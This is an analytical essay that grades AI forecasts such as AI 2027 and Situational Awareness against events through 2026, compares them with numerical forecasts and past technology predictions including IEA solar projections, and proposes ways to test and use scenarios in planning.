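| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | About 0.33 |
| Length of coding task AI can do | Two versions of the forecast | Same data for both | 1.04 or 0.66 |
| Speed-up of AI software research | Higher than the group now estimates | Rose, but from a lower start | 0.17 |

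OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading AI company reaches $500 billion two months later. OpenAI took six months, so it was four months late, which counts as well behind pace because it moved at about a third of the scenario's speed.

The figures for coding tasks come from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It estimates how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that an AI completes 80% of the time. Progress was 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the graph that the AI Futures Project first published with *AI 2027*, but that graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's own model, which did not have the error. Progress was therefore either a third slower than forecast or about on schedule, depending on which forecast a grader uses.

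For 2025, the scenario overestimated AI capability, as measured by SWE-bench, but slightly underestimated what customers would pay. These results go against the usual criticism that scenarios leave out institutional friction. If that were the main omission, the technology should have arrived on time and revenue should have come late. However, the customers were mostly individuals, software developers and technology firms, which face less friction than hospitals do.

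The writers were also right to expect weak demand for early assistants. OpenAI released an agent of this kind in July 2025, and it struggled to find users.

### Objections to the figure

Critics object that the 65% mostly reflects test scores and data centre construction, which are poor guides to what AI achieves in use. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the group's own multiplier for that was 0.17, so on this view the most important part of the scenario was moving at about a sixth of the predicted pace.

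The group replies that much of the 0.17 comes from a mistaken starting point, not from misjudging the rate of change. When it wrote the story, it thought AI was already speeding up research noticeably. METR then ran a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The group lowered its estimate for early 2025, and its new estimate for the end of that year is about the same as its old one for the beginning. AI research had therefore not sped up at all in nine months compared with the old starting point, but it had sped up a good deal compared with the new one.

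This speed-up is also very hard to measure. According to the AI Futures Project, a later METR study found that AI made developers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks those numbers are too low because developers who find AI useful were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its staff in April 2026, the average answer was about 4. Kokotajlo's estimate is 2. Because a grader can get almost any multiplier between 1.04 and 4, the result should probably carry less weight than revenue, which companies have to count.

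Another objection is that the writers graded themselves. They reported that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, but some of those were easy. For example, the story describes companies writing a long document of rules and training their models to follow it, which the group admits was already happening when it published. The group was stricter about the leading company's lead over its rivals, which is three to nine months in the story but which it now puts at zero to two months. One reader asked which company the group regarded as the leader, since different companies are ahead in different areas.

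An outside check in the autumn of 2025 was more favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that events were about one month behind the story, because everything due by August had essentially happened by the end of September. The story was only six months old, so events that should have taken five months took six, a multiplier of 0.83. The check covered only the predictions that were easiest to verify.

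### AI 2027 in late 2026

The AI Futures Project graded the story again in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%, summarized as about 75%, up from 65%. Part of the rise comes from a change in which predictions were graded, so it can't be read as a measured acceleration. The group dropped the benchmark forecasts for mid-2025, which had scored badly, and the forecasts of computing power for late 2025, which had mostly scored well. It also began to grade the research speed-up separately for public models and for models that companies keep internal.

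The largest error found in the August grading concerned public attention to AI. The group measured this with one survey question, and the answers had not changed, although it believes people talk about AI much more than they did. The story also seems to have been wrong about China, where the leadership "wakes up" in mid-2026, merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a priority. The group thinks it would probably have heard if this had happened. However, the best Chinese models were closer to the best American ones than the story predicted, about four months behind rather than about six, according to one index of capabilities.

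The story gives the leading company annualised revenue of $55 billion at the end of 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing a securities filing, reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That is $68 billion annualised, so the real leader passed the story's figure months early.

The comparison is starker on the story's own schedule. Its company triples in a year, from $18 billion to $55 billion. At a steady growth rate, it would have reached about $36 billion by mid-August, the midpoint of the third quarter. Anthropic was at almost twice that level.

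The result depends on which company counts as the leader. *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in late summer. If Anthropic accounted for $68 billion of the later figure, OpenAI was at about $37 billion, almost exactly on the story's schedule. The writers invented a company called OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real one, so the story's revenue is compared with whichever firm is doing best, which makes the prediction somewhat easier to meet.

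Anthropic's growth had slowed by then. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, after rising 144% the quarter before, and the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term contracts for computing power. High revenue shows that customers value the product at its current price, but not that the company can supply it at a profit.

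Revenue also combines several stages of deployment, since it rises when more people subscribe, when subscribers use AI more, and when they switch to more expensive models. Benaich's report finds that the cost of running a model with a given test score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 92% a year. If customers had stuck to the same quality, they would have had to use AI far more to keep revenue constant. Many bought better models instead, so nobody can calculate the growth in use from revenue alone.

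The story's valuation forecast looks weaker than its revenue forecast. In the story, the leading company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. OpenAI raised money in February at a valuation of $840 billion, about a third of that, with ten months of the year left.

The measure on which *AI 2027* did worst, how much AI speeds up AI progress, has changed the most since the first grading. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2 to the power 0.8), which they calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

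The estimate surprised them because in August even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The estimate also covers only one company, and some of their methods rely on AI researchers' reports of their own productivity, which METR's trial suggests people can misjudge.

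If the estimate is right, AI companies are deploying AI in their own work faster than anyone else is. This fits the AI Futures Project's argument that slow adoption in hospitals would not slow AI research. The estimate does not show how soon AI will do most of the work elsewhere.

### The likeliest path and the median date

Grading a story as though its dates were medians can make its writers look more biased than they are. Soon after the writers revised their dates in January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. Kokotajlo replied, "Our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", and said they had since become a bit longer.

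The August forecasts show how far apart the two kinds of date can be. They concern an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by January 2027 (about 5 months after the forecast), 50% by November 2027 (about 15 months) and 90% by April 2030 (about 44 months).

Each number is roughly three times the one before, which fits a lognormal distribution with a median of 15 months and a sigma of about 0.85. Its mode is 15 × e^(−0.85²), or about 7 months. On this fit, the most likely date for an automated coder was around March 2027, eight months before Kokotajlo's median, but the chance of one arriving by that March was only about 20%.

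That 20% matches Alexander's description of *AI 2027* in Astral Codex Ten as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, although he was referring to an earlier forecast. Lifland's August forecast is much more lopsided, with a 10% date of June 2027, a median of January 2030 and a 90% date of October 2070, a range that no single story could represent.

The same reasoning gives a fairer standard for the 65% figure. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2027 and his median was 2028. Counting from April 2025 to the middle of each year, his median implies that events would take about 3.25 years instead of the story's 2.25, or 0.69 times the story's pace. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best programmers was 2030, while the story puts it in March 2027, which implies about 0.37 times the story's pace.

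A result of 65% was thus slightly slower than Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland expected, although they co-wrote the story. The calculation assumes steady progress, which neither of them believes in, and the predictions for 2025 were closer to plain extrapolations than to a fast case. It still suggests that a careful writer of such a story should expect a multiplier below 1. To find out whether the writers were biased, a grader has to compare events with the writers' median forecasts.

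In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. By August 2026 it was November 2027. In November 2026 all the group's forecasters expected a stronger system, one that would make a company willing to dismiss its human AI researchers, to arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. Kokotajlo's median thus moved about two years earlier during 2026, while the group's grade for the story rose only from 65% to 75%.

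### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner's essay is more an argument than a story, but it lays out a timeline in which companies spend ever more on computing power, AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027, the American government takes charge of the most advanced project in 2027 or 2028, and superintelligence follows. Readers published several scorecards of its predictions in the first half of 2026. Some relied heavily on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to find and assess the evidence, so their verdicts are less useful than the figures behind them.

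| Prediction | Stage or condition | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms college graduates at much knowledge work | Capability | 2025 or 2026 | On track by mid-2026, with a score of about 83% on GDPval, a test of professional tasks |
| Freely downloadable models fall behind | Availability | No date | Wrong, since they were three to six months behind |
| AI revenue of $100 billion a year | Adoption and intensity | Mid-2026 | About two months late for two companies combined |
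| Investment grows towards a trillion dollars | Supply of computing power | Late 2020s | Ahead |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher | Substitution | 2027 | Not yet due |
| An American government AI project | Government action | 2027 or 2028 | Not yet due |

In March 2026, revenue looked like the essay's clearest miss, because even a generous count came to about $60 billion a year with three months left. One commenter thought that being off by less than a factor of two was not bad, and later figures soon supported this. According to *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026*, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached $105 billion by late summer. If it grew at a steady rate from $30 billion in January, it was about $77 billion at the end of June and passed $100 billion in the second half of August.

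That is about two months late for a prediction made two years ahead, or about 0.92 of the predicted pace. Including other companies' AI revenue would bring the date forward. If Aschenbrenner meant that one company would reach $100 billion, the prediction has failed so far, since Anthropic was at $68 billion in the third quarter.

The verdict changed within six months because revenue was growing so fast. At that speed, a company 40% short of a target may be only a few months late, so the length of the delay is more informative here than the ratio of actual to predicted revenue. Reporting only that revenue was at 60% of the predicted level would have made the forecast seem much worse than it was.

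Aschenbrenner did best on investment. Scorecards consistently show that it has exceeded his projections, and Anthropic's filing alone lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. He did well here partly because companies can decide to spend money without waiting for customers to change how they work, and because the companies spending it read the same forecasts. Construction still limits how soon they can use what they buy.

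He also expected the computing power used to train the best models and the efficiency of their algorithms each to grow by a factor of about 3.2 a year, which together would make training about ten times as effective every year. A review after one year found this roughly right, with individual models up to a factor of about three above or below the trend.

Aschenbrenner was clearly wrong about models that anyone can download. He thought they would fade because American companies would keep their best algorithms secret. By mid-2026, Chinese developers such as DeepSeek were offering open models only a few months behind the leaders for much less money. Defenders of the essay point out that the very best models are still proprietary, and that some Chinese developers may have caught up by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. But if distillation works that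 well, keeping algorithms secret does not protect a lead for long, and his policy advice was based on the assumption that it would.

For deployment, the error means he made advanced AI too scarce. A hospital or bank that isn't allowed to send its data to an American AI company can run an open model on its own computers, and a start-up can adapt one without asking permission. Cheap open models remove some of the barriers that critics say scenario writers leave out, though a hospital still has to validate the model it runs.

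## Whether the story form causes the error

The three scenarios of general AI err in both directions, but grading them can't show whether their writers would have done better without a story. To find out, we need to compare the scenarios with forecasts of similar things by people who gave only a number or a date. Several groups have collected such forecasts, and many of the errors in them look like the errors in the stories.

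### Number forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran the survey of point forecasts that Epoch AI analysed. The survey opened at the end of 2024, and 421 people predicted what the state of AI would be a year later. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents shared much of the outlook of *AI 2027*, which makes them a good comparison group.

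| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Actual, end of 2025 | Pace multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
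| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The multipliers are based on straight-line progress, and two of the starting points went out of date while the survey was open, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. That model raised the best SWE-bench score to about 72% and the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Starting from those scores, the multipliers are 0.56 for SWE-bench and 1.04 for FrontierMath.

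The forecasts of test scores were mostly close. The largest errors concerned deployment and public opinion. Revenue grew more than twice as much as respondents expected, while public concern rose less than they expected and barely moved. Part of the revenue error came from the survey itself, which gave an old figure for OpenAI. But many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold from the correct starting total of about $6.4 billion.

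Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421 and still predicted only about $17 billion. She also overestimated progress on almost every test. She pointed out that people are usually criticised for the reverse, underestimating test scores and overestimating usefulness. For December 2026 she predicted combined annualised revenue of $110 billion, with a one-in-five chance of more than $300 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by late summer, so her median will probably be too low again.

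*AI 2027* predicted revenue more accurately than the survey did. The story gave its leading company $18 billion in revenue at the end of 2025, more than survey respondents expected from three companies combined, and the real leader had about $20 billion. However, the story came out in April 2025, when newer figures were available. Both the story and the survey predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred, and both overestimated public concern about AI.

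People with similar beliefs made similar errors about test scores and public concern, whether or not they wrote a story. The comparison covers only a few questions, and some respondents had probably read stories about AI, so it cannot rule out an effect of the story form. It does suggest that any such effect is smaller than that of forecasters' existing beliefs.

### Yearly predictions and expert panels

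Since 2018 Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report has ended with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which its own editors grade in the following year's edition. Of the 69 predictions graded, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 failed. If partly right predictions count as half, predictions about industry, which include adoption and products, scored 75%, compared with 63% for research and 38% for investment. Forecasters who understood the technology but not its use would do better on research than on industry, though the industry score is based on only ten predictions.

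The editors attribute most of their misses to timing. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China, which happened by 2022. But this kind of prediction mostly reveals cases where the editors expected something too early. A forecast that something will happen within a year fails if the event is late, but it succeeds even if the event comes in the first week. The record can show that the editors underestimated the pace of change only when they predicted that something would decline or not happen, as when they wrongly expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off.

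The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by asking for probabilities and quantities. The 169 participants in its 2022 tournament included specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions). By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had given this a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI questions, the specialists gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

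Both groups were much too optimistic about climate technology, even though they made their forecasts without writing stories. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, 32 times the actual amount, and the specialists' was 0.60 million, 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

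The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in either group failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even a rule that assumed no change. The median of all their forecasts did slightly better than the no-change rule but no better than the trend rule.

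The institute has since set up a panel of AI experts that answers questions about adoption. According to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page, the panel's median forecast is that generative AI will assist 4% of American work hours in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Traders on that page gave a 52% chance that the 2027 figure would be below 10%, so they expected slightly more than the panel.

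The panel's forecasts rise by about 0.37 a year in log-odds to 2027 and by 0.31 a year after that. Gallup's figure for daily use of AI at work rose by 0.54 in the latest year. If hours grow as quickly as daily use, the panel's forecast will be too slow. The later forecasts can't be checked yet, but a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming will probably settle the matter. They ask American workers how many of their hours involve AI, and the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog reports that the share of hours has risen steadily.

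### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

Herman Kahn, whose work at RAND began the use of scenarios in planning, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book contains both scenarios and a plain list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright had eight experts rate each item on the list and published the results in 2002. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the panel judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate. The pervasive use of computers in business was among the best forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst.

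Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would agree with 90% to 95% of the items on their main list of innovations. Muehlhauser, who studied forecasting for the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant something weaker and concluded that they probably did not. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, to which they assigned odds of between one to five and five to one. Five to one is a probability of 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list a higher probability than that.

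They were overconfident in their list but far more modest about their scenarios, warning that a "surprise-free" projection might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be likelier than any alternative. Nobody has graded the scenarios the way the list was graded, so we can't say which part of the book was more accurate.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. He attributes the difference to trends already visible in 1967, when computers were becoming steadily cheaper and more capable. The economist John Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, judged that Kahn and Wiener's institute had expected too much change in materials, transport, medicine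 and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. Some of the missing products were technically feasible but unwanted, such as automated grocery stores, of which Kay wrote "we don't want them".

In a larger study for the US Defense Department, Carie Mullins and her colleagues extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of a forecast, such as its subject and where it was published. Only two made a statistically significant difference: forecasts with shorter time horizons were more accurate, and quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Experts were best at predicting whether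 something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. This is the best evidence against a general bias towards predicting events too early. However, researchers can measure a timing error exactly only once the event has happened, so a forecast of something that never happened may not count as too early.

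Numerical methods may also look more accurate because of what they are used to forecast. People use trends to forecast things that have trends, such as the speed of computer chips, and use judgement for the rest. If chips are easier to predict than transport, numerical methods will look better even if they add nothing. The studies did not randomly assign topics to methods, so they can't separate the effect of the method from that of the topic. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, raises this problem about research on long-range forecasts in general. He also found that such forecasts are often too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, which might mean access for thousands of people or for billions.

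Arb Research scored predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, but took them all from essays, interviews and other non-fiction, so the scores don't show how accurate their stories were. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time, mostly on predictions at least 30 years ahead. In *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the scoring, called their record mediocre but not hopeless. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed past predictions and considers the record of futurists quite bad, according to *Linkpost Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

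### Solar power

The International Energy Agency's annual scenarios come from a large computer model and have no characters or plot, but for years their projections of solar power were much too low. In 2010 the agency projected 294 gigawatts of solar capacity for 2030, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world passed that level more than ten years early. Researchers at LUT University in Finland examined the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and wrote in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were mostly accurate, but the projections of solar growth were consistently too low.

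In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, Koomey describes how each year the agency updated its starting point to match the latest installations, then projected that annual installations would stay at that level. They grew instead, and the next outlook repeated the error from a higher starting point.

Koomey, an energy researcher, argues that the flat line is internally inconsistent. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20% to 25% each time total production has doubled. If the world has 400 gigawatts and adds 100 gigawatts a year for twenty years, it ends up with 2,400 gigawatts. That is about 2.6 doublings, so the cost should fall by 44% to 52%. At about half the price, people would probably buy more panels each year. He suspects the model limited the share of wind and solar power that electricity grids could absorb.

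The IEA defended its caution about solar power in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Installations had grown by 27% a year for five years and reached 97 gigawatts in 2017, but the IEA doubted that this could continue because solar depended on government support, needed enormous investment, and would produce less valuable electricity as more panels generated power at the same time of day. Annual wind installations had fallen from 65 to 44 gigawatts in two years, even though wind power had also become cheaper. Critics want AI scenarios to include obstacles of this kind.

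If yearly installations had kept growing by 27% a year, they would have reached about 517 gigawatts in 2024 (97 × 1.27⁷). According to the LUT researchers, the actual figure was 593 gigawatts. Even the agency's ambitious 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had yearly installations peaking at 657 gigawatts in 2040. The friction was real, but the agency overestimated its effect and underestimated how much falling panel prices would help to overcome it.

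The International Energy Agency usually replies that a scenario is not a forecast, which is partly fair here. Its main scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, but China raised its solar target for 2020 from 1.8 gigawatts in 2008 to 105 gigawatts in 2016. Some of the error therefore came from policies that the scenario deliberately left out. A critic quoted in pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complained that this reply made every error excusable. A deliberately conservative assumption might explain one low projection, but the agency published low projections for years while governments kept strengthening their policies.

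Other modellers made similar errors. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares solar costs in models of the climate and economy with a forecast based on past trends. In 85% of the model scenarios, costs are above the forecast's median, and in several the world has less solar capacity in 2040 than it has today. The paper attributes much of the gap to out-of-date inputs, since many scenarios overstate even the current cost. An earlier trend-based forecast, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), assumed cumulative production would grow by 32% a year. The paper warned that this gave higher numbers than most of the literature, which expected growth to slow because the sun does not always shine and storage was expensive.

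The agency may be repeating the pattern. According to Mercom India's *Global Renewable Capacity to Reach 4,600 GW by 2030*, the slower scenario in a more recent outlook keeps solar installations near their current record of about 540 gigawatts a year until 2035, though sources differ on the current figure. The forecast may be right this time, since growth has to stop eventually.

Solar is often cited because the forecasting error was so large and lasted so long. It therefore does not show that models usually underestimate the speed of deployment, but it does show that people can make the same timing error year after year without a narrative.

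### Choosing the most striking story

Some apparent bias may come from the choice of stories to read. Suppose that a new technology will take ten years to spread, and that several people each write a story about it. They are unbiased, in that each is as likely to be too early as too late. Their forecasts follow a lognormal distribution with a median of ten years and a sigma of 0.5, so about two thirds fall between 6 and 16.5 years. If newspapers report only the fastest story because it is the most exciting, readers will probably see a forecast that is too early.

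| Stories written | Typical date in the fastest one | Chance that it is too early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 50% |
| 3 | 6.6 years | 88% |
| 10 | 4.7 years | 99.9% |
| 30 | 3.7 years | Over 99.9% |

With ten stories, the public one will typically have a pace multiplier of about 0.47, even if no writer made a systematic mistake. A critic who graded only famous stories would conclude that storytellers predict deployment twice as fast as it happens. The geometric mean of all ten stories would fall between 8.5 and 11.7 years about two times in three.

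The same rule can make forecasters look too slow. If people remember only the slowest of the ten stories, the forecast they remember is typically 21 years. Something like this may have happened with solar, where a chart comparing the agency's flat projections with rising actual installations became famous among energy analysts.

This kind of selection can affect point forecasts too. Far more people remember Hinton's remark about radiologists than Siegel's prediction that there would be more radiologists. Muehlhauser notes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few examples that support the writer's opinion, successful forecasts if the writer thinks it works and failed ones if not.

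A grader can reduce selection bias by choosing which predictions to grade before knowing how they turned out. Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, whether or not their predictions were any good. Agrawal and colleagues searched systematically for timelines about self-driving cars and still found that the dates were too early, so selection by newspapers cannot explain that error. The forecasters might explain part of it, since Agrawal and colleagues suspected that the cautious ones had declined to give dates.

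### Interests, occupations and horizons

Companies have a reason to give early dates, which attract customers and investors. New Space Economy adds that government offices may describe a technology as promising in order to protect their budgets, and that researchers may do so to draw attention to their field. Companies did give the earliest dates for self-driving cars, but researchers' dates were also too early, and both groups gave dates without telling stories. An interest in selling therefore explains some optimism, but it would bias a list of dates as much as a story.

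People who write about a technology have usually chosen to work on it, which is different from selling it. The specialists in the 2022 tournament probably expected quick progress in their own fields because they believed in them. That kind of belief could also explain why respondents to the AI Digest survey expected many more Americans to name technology as the country's main problem than did. Epoch AI's analysis compares the overestimate to the common complaint that technologists overrate their own subject's importance. Belief in the technology does not explain why the same respondents underestimated how much customers would pay.

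Comparisons between narrative and numerical forecasts also tend to mix time horizons. Kahn and Wiener looked 33 years ahead, RethinkX 13, *AI 2027* about two and a half, and the AI Digest survey one. Since accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens, the survey would have an advantage even if all the forecasters were equally skilled.

The same problem can arise within a single story. Writers usually have a technology work first and spread later, so their claims about deployment come in later chapters than their claims about capability. Kokotajlo's 2021 story, for instance, became less accurate with each year. Someone who compared early technical claims with later social ones would conclude that the writer understood technology better than society, even though part of the difference came from the dates. A fair comparison would use technical and social claims about the same year.

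The evidence so far suggests that whether a forecast is based on measured trends or on judgement matters more than whether it is a number or a story. A story can follow a trend closely, as *AI 2027* did for computing power, and an expert can pick a number by intuition. Trends also mislead when the measured quantity is a poor proxy. Extrapolation predicted test scores well in 2025, but several companies' revenue grew much faster than any trend the respondents relied on.

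### An experiment on stories and numbers

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the same people the same topics and horizons and randomly choosing whether they write a story or give a number. Each participant might forecast ten topics, such as the share of clinics that will use an AI scribe in three years. They would write a dated story for five topics, chosen at random. For the other five, they would give a median date or figure and explain their reasons, spending as long on this as on the stories. Because each participant would do both, an unusually optimistic one would affect the stories and the numbers equally.

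After each story, the writer would give a median date. Researchers could then compare the date in the story, the writer's median after finishing it, and the medians of people who never wrote a story on that topic. If the story's date is earlier but the medians agree, the writer has chosen an exciting path or the most likely one, and labeling the story that way would fix the problem. If writing the story also moves the median, the form has changed what the writer believes. The distinction matters because a story's date can differ from its writer's median, as when Lifland co-wrote a story about 2027 while his own median was 2030.

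The researchers would have to register every story in advance and grade all of them, so that nobody could select only the memorable ones. The graders should see only the extracted claims, without knowing which came from stories. The topics should cover capability, adoption and substitution separately, because the story form might distort claims about one and not the others. The researchers could also require half the stories to include a paragraph on rules, payment and liability, which would test the friction hypothesis.

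Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in every other way, so if the story writers give earlier dates, writing a story caused the difference. Researchers would know this as soon as the forecasts came in, but they would have to wait to learn which group was more accurate.

The number of participants is manageable. If people's dates for one event have a sigma of 0.8 and d is the difference between the two groups in log time, a simple experiment with one forecast per person needs about

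n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / d²

people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If stories made people expect events twice as fast, d would be ln 2, or 0.69, and 21 people per group would be enough. If stories made them expect events 25% faster, d would be 0.22, and the experiment would need about 200 per group. That is about as many people in total as answered the AI Digest survey.

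When grading forecasts for bias, the number of topics matters more than the number of forecasters. Four hundred forecasts of one event are still only one test of whether people usually expect things too early, because a delay in that event affects every forecast of it. The AI Digest survey had 421 respondents but only 11 questions, so it measures precisely what respondents believed but only roughly how biased they were. A few dozen unrelated topics would give a much better measure of bias.

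Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether the story form causes errors in forecasts of how fast technology is deployed. In 2019 Muehlhauser wrote that the ideal way to learn what works in long-range forecasting would be to run well-designed experiments on many kinds of forecast. He had found no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided common flaws such as vague wording. He thought two projects by the psychologist Philip Tetlock might come closest, though they did not focus on long-range forecasts. Laboratory experiments on planning did assign people at random, and one showed that a story based on past behaviour can remove the optimism from students' predictions of when they will finish an assignment, but those predictions covered only their own work over a week or two.

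The closest thing to a test of stories against numerical forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose members answer numerical questions and also consider three written scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. However, the panel does not randomly assign people to one format. The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario is extremely aggressive. The institute also asked panellists what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities.

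The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's eighth round repeated a question from its first, in the summer of 2025, so researchers can follow how the same group's views change. If the institute asked a random half of the panel to write a short story with dated events before answering its next question about adoption, it could measure the story's effect within one round and grade the forecasts when the forecast date arrives.

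## Using scenarios in AI strategy

Few planners can wait for such an experiment, but they can still use a scenario whose pace they doubt, as long as they date each stage of deployment separately. Errors about different stages often have different causes.

### Dating each stage

Suppose an official has to advise American hospitals on how many radiologists to train. The official reads a story in which, by 2030, AI reports on half of all normal chest X-rays without a doctor looking at them. That would take at least six steps, each of which needs someone's consent or money. The table gives a delay for each step, starting from the end of 2026.

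| Stage | Who must agree or pay | Median delay | Date (end of year) | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the program recognises normal films reliably at hospitals new to it | Hospitals that lend scans and staff for trials | 1 year | 2027 | A trial at dozens of hospitals finds no drop in accuracy |
| Availability: a company may sell it for use without a doctor | The FDA | 2 years | 2029 | The FDA clears a chest X-ray program with no physician's reading on the label |
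| Payment and insurance | Medicare, Congress, malpractice insurers | 3 years | 2032 | Medicare sets a fee for a scan that no physician has read |
| Adoption: half of hospitals use it | Hospital boards, IT departments | 5 years | 2037 | A survey finds it in a tenth of hospitals |
| Intensity: it screens half of all chest X-rays | Heads of radiology | 2 years | 2039 | Most results are ready before a radiologist opens the film |
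| Substitution: nobody rechecks the films it calls normal | Radiologists, accreditation bodies | 3 years | 2042 | Hospitals drop the second look from their written procedures |

Some of these delays are based on the adoption of computer-aided mammography. Medicare began paying for that software three years after the FDA approved it, and nine years later doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Assuming the share was 5% when payment began, its log-odds rose by about 0.44 a year and it passed 50% after about seven years. The table divides those seven years between adoption and intensity. The delays for capability, availability and substitution are guesses, and the official should label them as such.

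The median delays add up to 16 years, which would end the sequence at the end of 2042, but that date is slightly too early. If each delay has about a two-in-three chance of falling between 0.6 and 1.65 times its median, and the delays are independent, the median for the whole sequence is about 17.6 years, in mid-2044, with an 80% chance that it ends between 2040 and 2050.

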